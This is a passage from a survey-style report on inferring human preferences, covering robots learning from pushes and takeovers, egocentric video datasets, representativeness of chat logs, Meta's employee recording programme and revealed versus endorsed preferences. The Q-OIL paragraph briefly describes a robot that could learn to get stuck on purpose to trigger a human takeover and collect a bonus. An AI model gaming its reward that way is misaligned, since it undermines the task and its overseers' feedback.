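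Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a real arm. The arm tilted a cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop, and the participants pushed it to correct it. They pushed less, and for less time, when the robot learned from their pushes than when it returned to its original plan. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 when it learned and 1.7 when it didn't, but they found it no more predictable. The researchers had chosen the correct path for each task and shown it to the participants beforehand, and the robot had only one weight to learn. The study therefore shows that people can convey a known objective by pushing, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

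### Pushes that change more than intended

People rarely push straight down. Suppose the same push also moves the arm towards the person, reducing its distance from them from 50 cm to 46, 42 and 46 cm at the three points. The total distance falls by 16 cm, so the robot lowers the weight on distance by 0.16, although the person never wanted the mug nearer. The robot now scores moving 5 cm closer to the person the same as moving 4 cm lower. The person then has to push the arm away again, which may tilt the mug.

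Losey and colleagues tried a simple remedy, updating only the weight on the feature that changed most. In the example, height changed by 20 cm and distance by 16 cm, so only the weight on height would change. Because a tilt in degrees can't be compared directly with a height in centimetres, they put all features on a common scale. In simulations with a person who tended to pull the arm towards their body, the remedy reduced the number of time steps with a correction from 5.2 to 3.6.

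In tests with twelve real people, updating one feature at a time brought the weights closer to the right ones when the cup was both tilted and too high. When only the height was wrong, this method preserved the cup's angle but learned the height less well. It produced fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, but people's corrections took about as much time and force as before.

A person can also push a robot because of something the robot has no feature for. If someone moves the arm away from a sleeping cat and the robot has features only for height and distance, it will explain the push by one of those. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) observe that such a push looks like a poor way of achieving any objective the robot can represent. Their robot learns less from such pushes, which reduced unintended learning in a test with people,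 though it still doesn't learn about the cat. Mehta and Losey learn a reward from scratch, without hand-written features, by comparing the person's input with nearby alternatives.

Treating each push separately causes another error. Someone may need one push to lower the robot's arm and a second to straighten the mug that the first push tilted. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* argues that such corrections should be interpreted together because information is lost when they are interpreted one at a time.

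### Stopping the robot and taking over

Switching a robot off is a cruder correction. Jeon and colleagues compare two paths, stopping and carrying on, which are identical up to the switch-off. If rewards add up over time, the rewards from that shared part cancel. Switching off a robot halfway through pouring tea is therefore evidence against the rest of the pouring, but not about how it picked up the pot. It also doesn't show what the person would have wanted the robot to do instead of standing still, and they may have switched it off only because the phone rang.

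A takeover shows more, because the person goes on to demonstrate an alternative. This happens when an operator grabs a robot's controls, and when a driver brakes or steers against a driver-assistance system. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, extract three kinds of evidence from a supervised drive:

- While the driver leaves the system alone, its actions count as good enough.
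- Its actions in a short period before the takeover count as bad.
- The driver's own actions count as better than the alternatives in the same situation, and the system learns to imitate them.

The method learns a cost $Q(s,a)$ for action $a$ in situation $s$. This cost must be at most some threshold $B$ for good-enough actions, above $B$ for bad ones, and lower for the driver's action than for any other. A system that only imitated the driver would learn how to recover from the edge of the road, but not to stay away from it. In tests with a real and a simulated car, the method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control.

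The result depends on how long a period counts as bad. Suppose a car starts to drift after 16 seconds, the driver takes over after 20, and the rule marks the two seconds before the takeover as bad. The rule then counts the first two seconds of drifting as good enough. If the driver instead took over just because they wanted to leave at the next exit, the rule marks two seconds of faultless driving as bad.

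Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) say in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that people often take over late, because they get distracted and because, as a system improves, they trust it to recover by itself. The person supervising their simulated cars sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes waited to see whether the car would correct itself. Training on late takeovers worked less well than training on prompt ones, because late takeovers demonstrated how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the road.

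Their remedy is to ask drivers afterwards roughly how tolerant they were being. If a driver tolerating 5 points of accumulated error took over, that part of the drive contained more than 5 points. If the driver left another part alone while tolerating only 3, it contained at most 3, so it was better. If the tolerance there had been 8, that part could have contained up to 8 points, and the two parts could not be ranked. The system learns a cost function from the valid comparisons, and in simulation it crashed less often than systems that ignored the delays.

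*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) turns human takeovers into the kind of preference pair used to train chat assistants. While the person is in control, the robot's model keeps predicting what the robot would have done on its own. That prediction becomes the rejected option, and the actions the robot actually carried out over the next few steps become the preferred one. If the person gives back control before those steps end, the preferred option can include some actions chosen by the model.

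People's corrections are often far from ideal, although methods that use such pairs rely on the assumption that the person acts better than the robot. For *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers estimated that people's actions during corrections were worse than those in human demonstrations and did not consistently bring the robot closer to success. People stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress for a while, and the quality of its latest action barely predicted when they did so. Some also showed the robot a different solution from the one it was learning, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right when either would work.

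Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use takeovers as suggestions about what to try. The robot gets a small bonus for actions the person took, and the bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer. The calculation keeps the bonus from raising the value of earlier actions. Otherwise the robot would learn to get stuck so that a person would take over and it would receive the bonus. Success rates were 10% to 50% higher than with competing methods.

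### When nobody intervenes

Leaving a robot alone is weak evidence of approval. A person who steps in only when things go badly accepts a wide range of mediocre behaviour, so their inaction doesn't show which acceptable path they prefer. People also fail to step in when they don't notice a failure.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, measured how often people correct a robot arm. Sixty people each watched the arm try to put 64 coloured shapes into holes and corrected it by hand when they saw fit. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half.

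| | Good robot (75%) | Poor robot (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

People held the good robot to a higher standard and stepped in earlier, while they seem to have given the poor robot the benefit of the doubt. The researchers had expected people to trust the good robot and overlook its mistakes.

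These rates determine how much can be learned from an uncorrected attempt. The poor robot was heading for failure 48 times, and people failed to correct it in about 5.4 of those cases. They also left 15.7 of its 16 successes uncorrected, so about a quarter of the uncorrected attempts were failures. For the good robot, the share was about 1%. A developer who treats inaction as approval will therefore make the most mistakes early in training, when the robot performs worst. Wang and colleagues conclude instead that a lack of correction is less trustworthy with a good robot, but they base this on a separate figure that is inconsistent with the rates in the table.

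### What a tidy room reveals

People also leave evidence of their preferences when no robot is present. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy walkway, people have presumably been walking around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses such evidence to fill gaps in a robot's instructions. For example, a person who sends a robot to the far door may forget to say that it shouldn't break anything on the way.

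Their method looks at a single state of the room, $s_0$, and considers every way in which a person could have produced it:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts that end in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

The Boltzmann choice model gives the probability of each possible sequence of past actions for a person with weights $\theta$, and the method looks for the weights that make the observed room most likely. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on half of their walks through the room, someone who cared never would, and both kinds of person are equally likely beforehand. If the vase is intact after one walk, the probability that the person cares rises from 50% to 67%. If it is still intact after five walks, the probability is 97%. If the vase stands in a corner that nobody passes, it would survive either way, so the probability stays at 50%.

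Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds with a simulated resident.

| What the robot finds | What the method infers | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| An intact vase near the resident's route | Broken vases are bad | Walks round it |
| A toy train running on its track | Broken trains are bad; the train's position doesn't matter | Lets it run |
| Two apples in a basket that used to be empty | Apples belong in the basket | Picks more apples |
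| A running train, and one battery where there used to be two | The train should run; fewer batteries are better | Uses the last battery to keep the train running |
| An intact vase far from the resident's route | Nothing about vases | Breaks it on the way to the door |

A simpler rule that penalised any change to the room made the robot break the train at once to keep the train in place. The inferred dislike of batteries is also wrong, though harmless here. The room would look the same whether the resident wanted to keep the train running or to get rid of batteries.

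In the last test, the robot knew where the resident had started. When it didn't know, it also considered starting points from which the shortest route led through the vase, and it then avoided breaking the vase. If the robot assumes that the resident has been active for much longer than they have, it still learns what to leave alone, but it picks fewer apples because two apples in a hundred steps suggest a lack of interest in them.

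All of this requires a model of what people could have done and what happens by itself. Without one, the robot can't tell whether someone put the apples in the basket or they fell there. The researchers supplied the rules of each world and the list of relevant features by hand, which nobody can do for a real home. The method also misses preferences that no one had to act on, such as wanting oxygen in the air.

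### Video of people using their hands

Video can supply the part that Shah's method has to imagine, namely the movements that lead from one state of a room to the next. In 2025 and 2026, developers collected it mainly for another purpose, to teach robots how to handle objects. Most of it is first-person (egocentric) video from a camera on the head. *ZEGO* (2026), *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) and *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) give the sizes of some collections:

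| Collection | Hours | Content |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 | Unscripted kitchen work |
| EgoDex | 829 | Handling objects at a table, with 3D tracking |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | Daily life in several cities |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 | 7,831 | Handling objects, with hand actions labelled |
| EgoScale | Over 20,000 | Handling objects, with actions labelled |
| Dyna-2 | 1,000,000 | Human video |

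The datasets differ as much in who recorded them as in size. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) contains footage of skilled workers doing their jobs, while *ZEGO* consists of clips selected from those people have posted on the web. Ego4D's documentation mentions limits on who took part and on camera battery life. Because of the battery limit, long activities are probably rarer in the footage than in life.

Human video helps robots. Dyna-2's developers kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1,000 hours to a million. Average performance on 14 physical tasks rose from 20% to 53%, or about 11 points for each tenfold increase if the growth was even. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, success on four real tasks rose at each of four steps as the amount of video increased from 0 to 7,831 hours. *HumanScale* (2026) reports that human video prepared robots for unfamiliar situations better than recordings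 of robots did.

Human video is also quicker to make. *HubEgo-100K* cites an earlier system, EgoMimic, whose developers recorded 1,400 demonstrations an hour with people but only 135 with a robot. A robot trained on two hours of robot data and one hour of human data scored 128 points, compared with 74 after training on three hours of robot data. But in another study that *HubEgo-100K* cites, human video helped only once the robot's model had trained on enough different scenes, tasks and robot bodies. In one case, the success rate then rose from 32% to 71% in settings that appeared only in the human video.

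*HumanEgo* (2026) trained robots on minutes of human video, without any robot data. The robots averaged 92.5% success on four tasks, 41 percentage points higher than when they were trained on recordings of a remote-controlled robot made in the same amount of time. The video came from glasses that used two cameras to track the hands, and success fell sharply with only one camera.

### Knowing how to move and knowing what someone wants

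These figures measure whether a robot completes tasks that researchers chose. A video of someone drying a plate can teach a robot how to grip and turn a plate, but it doesn't show whether the person would rather have left the plate in the rack or wants a robot to touch it. *EgoStudy* (2026) lists hand motion and the effect on the scene as two things developers take from such footage, and neither is a preference.

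To infer a preference from video, an analyst needs to know what else the person could have done. Video has an advantage over most logs because it can show those alternatives. If someone looks along a row of mugs and takes the chipped one, the camera also records the mugs they passed over. *ActiveScale* (2026) notes that head movements reflect what people are looking for, and uses them to teach robots where to look. The same movements could help establish which options a person noticed.

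Recorded movement reveals people's preferences only if they chose what to do. Many recordings follow a script, and when people are instructed to "put the red cup on the left", the position of the cup reveals what the scriptwriter wanted. Unscripted footage such as EPIC-KITCHENS-100 is better evidence of preference, but makes up a small part of the total. Arranged surroundings have the same problem. For example, an intact vase in a laboratory kitchen reflects the care of the staff.

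### Different bodies and shared rooms

How people move and arrange things depends on what their bodies can do as well as what they want. Someone may slide a heavy box along the floor because they can't lift it, and a robot that could lift it easily might conclude that boxes should stay on the floor. A wheelchair user may keep the mugs on the lowest shelf because the others are out of reach, but that reason may no longer apply if a robot will be fetching the mugs.

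Physical corrections depend on a person's strength and reach as well as their preferences. In the update rule, half the force produces half the change in the weights, so a frail person who pushes half as hard as a strong one appears to care half as much, even if both want the same thing. Someone who can reach only the elbow of a robot arm can't push its hand in the direction they would choose.

The mismatch also limits what robots can copy. *HumanEgo* maps the thumb and index finger onto a two-jaw gripper, so it can't reproduce movements that need the other fingers, such as turning a key within the hand. Its precision levelled off at about one centimetre. *HumanScale* points out that human video contains no robot commands, so these are estimated from hand positions. An error in such an estimate can look like a habit of the person.

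Several people usually share a home, and its state depends on who acted last. Suppose one housemate puts the scissors in a drawer every evening and another leaves them on the table every afternoon. A robot will infer that the household wants them in the drawer if it arrives in the morning, and on the table if it arrives in the late afternoon. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling the residents as people who have different tasks but want to leave the same things intact. That would protect the vase, which everyone wants unbroken, but it wouldn't settle where the scissors go.

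## Whose behaviour is missing, and how does consent change the data?

A model trained on chat logs learns mostly from the people who chat most, just as a household robot may learn mostly from whoever tidied last. Three gaps in the data cause this kind of error. Some people never use a product, so its logs contain nothing about them. Others use it but leave few traces, because they visit rarely or seldom react, like the readers who enjoy an answer without copying it. Even keen users do things that nothing records, such as asking a colleague instead or switching off data collection for a confidential task.

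A developer can give extra weight to people who appear rarely in a log. Weighting can't help with people who don't appear at all, so the developer has to recruit them. If the log doesn't record certain situations, the developer has to ask people about those situations or observe them another way.

### Who is in the public chat logs

The conversations in *WildChat* (2024) came from 204,736 IP addresses, with about five conversations per address. The public release includes each user's estimated country and region but not their age, education or occupation, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that nobody has a clear idea of how representative the users are. They reached the chatbot through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) says they are likely to be more interested in technology than most people.

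Even the users' country is uncertain. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) examined ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users. Simplified Chinese was the second most common language, at about 6%, although OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. Some of these users may have lived elsewhere, and others may have used virtual private networks, which make them appear to be in another country.

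Less is known about the people in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that its collectors recorded up to 210,000 IP addresses, but *RAW* (2026) points out that the public release has no user identifiers or timestamps. Outside researchers therefore can't tell which conversations came from the same person.

*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) compared the languages of 600 LMSYS conversations with estimates of the languages internet users speak. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations but 25.9% of internet users, while Chinese accounted for 1.8% and 19.4%. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each, when a proportional sample would have had about 31, 29 and 26 conversations in those languages. Some people writing in English may speak another language at home, so the sample may include more nationalities than these figures suggest, but it contains almost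 no evidence about what people want from an answer in Hindi. WildChat is more linguistically varied, with English making up 46% of its transcripts in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026).

The tasks in these logs are unusual too. Kirk and colleagues note that coding and software dominate LMSYS. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares a later, larger version of WildChat with conversations from Bing Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's search engine. The table shows how common four kinds of task were at the start and end of each study period.

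| Task | Copilot, start | Copilot, end | WildChat, start | WildChat, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 62.4% | 49.2% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| Gathering information | 12.7% | 19.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% | Almost none | Almost none |

Copilot isn't a neutral standard, because a search engine attracts simple lookups and the researchers used only its English-language interface. But they found that WildChat's mix of tasks was closest to that of Copilot's most active users, who had used it on at least 26 days in six months. These users wrote more complex messages and did more professional work than occasional users. A reward model trained on WildChat would therefore learn mostly from people who know how to write a detailed request.

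WildChat's later data include huge batches of requests with identical wording, for tasks such as translating text or extracting names, which suggests that they came from programs rather than from people having a conversation. Programs don't thank the assistant or complain, so the lack of thanks or complaints in these batches doesn't indicate whether the answers were good.

A log of early adopters won't become representative as those users gain experience. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Copilot users and found that individuals changed their habits very little. Copilot's users as a group moved towards more complex tasks, but mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. A developer who tracks only the early adopters will miss that change.

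Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories, which links each conversation to a known person. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) warns that its donors may use AI more than the general public and feel more comfortable sharing personal data. Donors could also leave out some conversations before uploading, even if they describe the history as complete.

### Recruiting people instead of waiting for them

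PRISM, a dataset of ratings collected by Kirk and colleagues, shows that developers who choose their participants can balance the sample and include people missing from chatbot logs. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. In Britain and the United States, they selected people to match the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they set up 33 country studies and limited the places in each, so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample. Among the participants, 15% had never used a language model, directly or inside another product, so no log of a chatbot's users could have included them.

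The sample was still more White, Western and educated than the world's population, and everyone in it spoke English. Adding the two census samples also increased the share of people from two countries that AI research already over-represents. But every rating comes with a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can see these imbalances and adjust for some of them.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether it matters who takes part. They let a narrow group choose its favourite model and then imposed that model on everyone else. Larger and more representative groups made choices that served the whole population better, especially minorities. Participants from very different backgrounds often opened with nearly the same request, so leaving out a group may barely change the list of topics but still change which answers rank highest.

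The study traded realism for this breadth. The researchers asked participants to hold two conversations about their values, two about something controversial and two about anything they liked. The ratings are curated labels, and they reflect how people judge answers on abortion or religion more than how they would use an assistant on an ordinary working day.

### Reweighting by group

When a log contains everyone but in the wrong proportions, a developer can correct the proportions. Suppose 20% of a product's users are heavy users, and they produce 80% of its records. In those records, heavy users prefer option X 70% of the time and other users prefer it 40% of the time. The correction uses each group's share of the population, $N_g/N$, instead of its share of the records:

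$$\hat{p} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,p_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of group $g$'s records that favour X. With 1,000 records, the calculation is as follows.

| | Heavy users | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Records that favour X | 560 | 80 | 640 |
| Weight (share of population ÷ share of records) | 0.25 | 4 | |
| Weighted records that favour X | 140 | 320 | 460 |

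Reweighting lowers the figure from 64% to 46%, so X goes from a majority to a minority. As with copied answers, large weights make the result less precise. If the records are independent, the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Repeated records from the same heavy user aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The 46% figure is right for a developer who wants the option that suits most people, and the 64% figure is right for one who wants to satisfy as many requests as possible, because heavy users make four fifths of the requests. A developer who trains on raw logs has in effect chosen the second aim, perhaps without realising it.

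Reweighting can't repair the absence of a whole group. Its weight would be its share of the population divided by zero. Suppose this product reaches only 70% of the people the developer wants to serve, and an unknown share $q$ of the others prefer X. The true figure is

$$0.7 \times 0.46 + 0.3\,q$$

which could be anything from 32% to 62%. Another million records from existing users would not narrow that range.

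Reweighting also fails when a group's recorded members differ from the rest of the group. Suppose half of the occasional users switch off data collection, and 60% of them prefer X, compared with 40% of those who stay in the log. Occasional users as a whole are then evenly split, and the true figure for all users is $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 54\%$. The reweighted estimate is still 46%, because the weight of 4 treats the occasional users who left as having the same preferences as those who stayed. This estimate is only slightly closer to the truth than the raw 64%, and it wrongly makes X the minority preference.

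Weighting users by group can reduce the bias caused by opt-outs. If lawyers are more likely than other users to switch off collection and also have different preferences, the developer can give more weight to the lawyers who remain. This works only if they have the same preferences as the lawyers who left, which the developer can't confirm from the log.

The developer also has to know who belongs to which group. Outsiders can't reweight LMSYS by user, because the release doesn't identify users. For WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson treated each scrambled IP address as one user. After they removed addresses that several people seemed to share, 2.5 million conversations remained from 1.8 million addresses. Most users may have come only once, or many may have returned under new addresses, which would make a heavy user look like several occasional ones.

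### Meta's recordings of its staff

An employer can avoid some of these gaps by recording everyone. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their work computers to collect training data, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, describes a tool that captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, along with occasional screenshots.

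Meta wanted to build agents that do office work, but said its models had trouble using features such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A memo said employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". The company promised to use the data only for training and not to assess performance. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* reports that when staff asked about opting out, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth replied that they could not do so on a company laptop.

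The tool covered more than 200 apps and websites. Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), another reprint of Reuters' reporting, states that Meta also acknowledged the tool would capture emails and direct messages that people in other countries sent to US staff. One employee analysed the log files and concluded that the tool also collected code changes, web addresses and copied text, and stored them without encryption. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer detailed questions about them.

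By early June, more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the programme. Some complained that the software drained their batteries or used up their home internet allowance. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It also offered full exemptions to remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who regularly handle sensitive information, and people who can't easily keep a laptop on a charger (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*).

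On 22 June, Meta said it would halt the programme while it investigated a security failure that had left sensitive employee data open to the whole company. The data reportedly included private conversations, performance data and transcripts (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). An employee had reported the problem in a formal security complaint. Quartz (2026) quotes a colleague who saw no sign of malicious access but was angry that Meta had not locked the data down as promised.

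The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta had not cancelled the programme, but had indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. The company had not said whether it ever used the recordings to train a model.

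### What coercion, opting out and awareness do to the recordings

Without an opt-out, the recordings could include people who would never have volunteered. That removes one kind of selection bias within the company, though the US staff of one technology firm are still a narrow group. But compulsion can also make the recorded behaviour less typical, because employees who can't refuse may move private messages to a phone, keep sensitive discussions for a meeting room, or avoid searching for help with something they feel they should know.

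Opting out removes some people and situations more than others. The 30-minute pause was meant for sensitive tasks, so it would have left those tasks out of the records of people who otherwise took part. Suppose a payroll clerk pauses the tool whenever salaries are on the screen, which is half the day. Doubling the clerk's weight to make up for the lost hours would only count the recorded emails and calendar entries twice. An agent trained on the recordings would still have no example of someone checking a salary before paying it.

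The full exemptions would have reduced coverage differently, by leaving fewer recordings of people with slow connections, people who work away from a desk and people who handle confidential records. An agent's mistakes could also be especially harmful to these people. For example, an agent that uploads large files without asking could use up a limited internet allowance.

Knowing that they are being recorded affects even people who never pause the tool. In the choice formula, a person who thinks a manager may be watching chooses according to $r(c) + m(c)$, where $r(c)$ is how much they value an act and $m(c)$ is how good they expect it to look. The analyst sees only the choice and may attribute it entirely to $r$. An employee who works through every item on a checklist may value the checklist, or may just want to be recorded using it.

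Meta's promise not to assess performance would make $m$ small for staff who believed it. But in May the company began laying off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its workforce, so staff had reason to be cautious. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a pharmacist whose employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments and questioned why she spent so long with each patient. A pharmacist in that position may shorten appointments to protect her job. A model trained on the appointment log could then infer that pharmacists prefer short conversations, or that patients need only short ones.

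### The arguments over workplace recording

Developers have a good reason to want recordings of real work. The crowdworkers and experts in the datasets described earlier did tasks in order to be recorded, so their recordings contain few interruptions, forgotten passwords or changes of plan. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone argued that agents need "real examples of how people actually use" computers. Bosworth's plan also relied on corrections, which staged demonstrations can't provide. He wanted agents to do most of the work and learn from the moments when employees felt they had to step in.

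According to digit.fyi, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued instead to staff that models learn "from watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were on average much more intelligent than the contractors a company could hire. That is an argument for a selective sample, which may help an agent learn efficient methods but does not improve coverage, because many of the agent's users will work differently from Meta's engineers.

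Employees objected that the tool could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared they were training their own replacements. Zuckerberg replied that Meta removed as much of the content as possible and did not use the recordings for surveillance. The security failure weakened that reply, since leaked data can harm people even if the company never meant to look at it.

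Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a group that helps employees organise, told the Associated Press that workers with the least power are often the first to face intrusive data collection. Broader coverage can therefore conflict with consent. Warehouse workers, for example, rarely appear in chat logs. Compulsory recording could bring them into the data, but largely because they are in a poor position to refuse.

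The need for realistic data doesn't by itself justify compulsion. A company could pay volunteers to record their normal work and let them delete parts of the recordings before anyone else sees them. The volunteers would differ from their colleagues, but the company could compare the two groups by job, seniority and software used, and recruit more people from underrepresented categories. It still wouldn't know how the people who refused behave, though compulsory recording would show this only as far as they act normally while being recorded.

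### Legal limits on collection

US workers have few protections against monitoring by their employers. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. One possible basis is consent, which must be informed, specific, freely given and possible to withdraw. European regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing. A company can also rely on its legitimate interests if people's rights don't outweigh them. The company then doesn't have to ask first, but people have a right to object.

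The GDPR also restricts reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB argued that this rules out feeding an employee's work chats into an AI model. Meta told the Irish regulator that data from EU employees was not part of the primary purpose of its mouse-click tracking tool. As of 1 June, the regulator had not opened a formal investigation, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026).

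Meta told staff that it would separate the recordings from information that identified employees, so it could not find or delete one person's data. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data deleted in many circumstances. The separation would also prevent the reweighting described above, because nobody could tell which recordings came from the same person. Giving each person a random code would allow both deletion and reweighting, but it would also make people easier to identify from a long record of their behaviour.

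Bodily signals can fall under stricter rules. The GDPR gives special protection to health data and to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. A record of where a user looked on a page is personal data if it can be linked to the user, but it is specially protected as biometric data only if the company uses it for identification. In the United States, Illinois requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry.

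Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which includes facial expressions, voice and the way someone types. An employer therefore can't train an office assistant on how annoyed staff look. The ban doesn't cover detecting a driver's tiredness, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. According to the European Commission's guidelines, it also doesn't cover inferring dissatisfaction from the words of a message. The same facial analysis of a customer at home isn't banned under this rule either, although other rules apply.

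For ordinary chat logs, default settings matter more than these bans. In 2025, OpenAI trained on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless users switched this off, but by default it did not train on business customers' data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed its policy that year and asked consumer users to choose, with the switch preset to allow training. Such defaults include everyone who never changes the setting. Excluding business accounts removes much of the work people do under a company contract, so a lawyer's consumer log may include holiday planning but no lease reviews.

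Under OpenAI's policy in 2025, if users who had opted out of training gave an answer a thumbs up or down, the company could still train on the whole conversation. These users would then appear in the training data only when an answer had pleased or annoyed them enough that they rated it.

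## Does behaviour show what people want or only what they do?

Even if a developer recorded everyone's behaviour, with full consent and no gaps, they could still misread what people want. The record would show that a user spent two hours with a chatbot one night, but not whether they were glad of it the next day. A revealed preference is one that a person's choice implies, while an endorsed preference is one the person would stand by on reflection. Surveys collect stated preferences, which are evidence of endorsed preferences but can differ from them because people may answer carelessly or say what sounds respectable.

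### The case for trusting choices

People have more reason to get a choice right than a survey answer, because a choice uses up their time or money. Choices also reflect how people trade one good thing against another. Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, report that Netflix moved away from predicted ratings because ranking by them can leave out films that members want to watch but wouldn't rate highly. For example, someone may give five stars to a documentary about a famine and still want to watch a comedy after work.

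Overruling choices also means somebody has to decide which ones to discount. A developer who discounts two hours of gossip videos but not two hours of chess has replaced the user's taste with their own.

### The case against

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach.

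Temptation is only one cause of such mistakes. Habit can make people open an app before they have decided to, and addiction changes how strongly a person craves the next dose. People also choose badly because they don't know of a better option or don't have one. An employee who consults the company chatbot forty times a day may have no other way to reach the helpdesk. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy afterwards, and some were happier.

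Unlike random slips, temptation and habit bias behaviour in a consistent direction, so more data doesn't cancel them out. The developer needs some account of how they affect choices.

### Two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model a person scrolling through a feed as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$, and when it does, the person moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and they count only its gains as value.

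While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth $v$ to it on average and takes up time worth $W$. Its interest survives each item with probability $q$, so it wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that, the person keeps scrolling for as long as the items appeal to the impulsive self. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, which take time and give nothing back. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected value $S$ are therefore

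$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both are zero. The table sets $W = 1$.

| Feed | $v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Padded with weaker items | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
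| Harder to put down | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Almost impossible to put down | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.8 lengthens the average visit from 5 items to 9 but cuts its value to the person from 5 to 1. An A/B test that measured session length would favour the change. At $p = 0.9$, the value of each visit would fall to −4, so the person would stop visiting. The model explains why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

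The padded feed and the feed that holds people's interest for longer produce sessions of the same length, although the second is worth five times as much. Padding is plausibly a problem for chat assistants too. A user who needs one line about refunds but gets it only after six messages has been poorly served, even though the session was long.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content with the longest sessions can be less valuable than the best content for only two reasons. Either it is harder to put down, or it holds the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value when no content is very hard to put down and all items are worth about the same. Suppose $p$ never exceeds 0.1, item values stay within 0.05 of 2, and the most valuable content holds people for five items. Choosing content by session length then gives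 the user at most 0.73 less value than the most valuable content, which is worth about 5.

Removing all temptation isn't the best policy either, because tempting items are sometimes better. If each item is worth $2 + p$ and $q$ is 0.8, value peaks at 6.5, when visits last 6.2 items, of which 1.2 are unwanted. A platform that maximised session length would extend visits to 14.5 items, where the value is zero.

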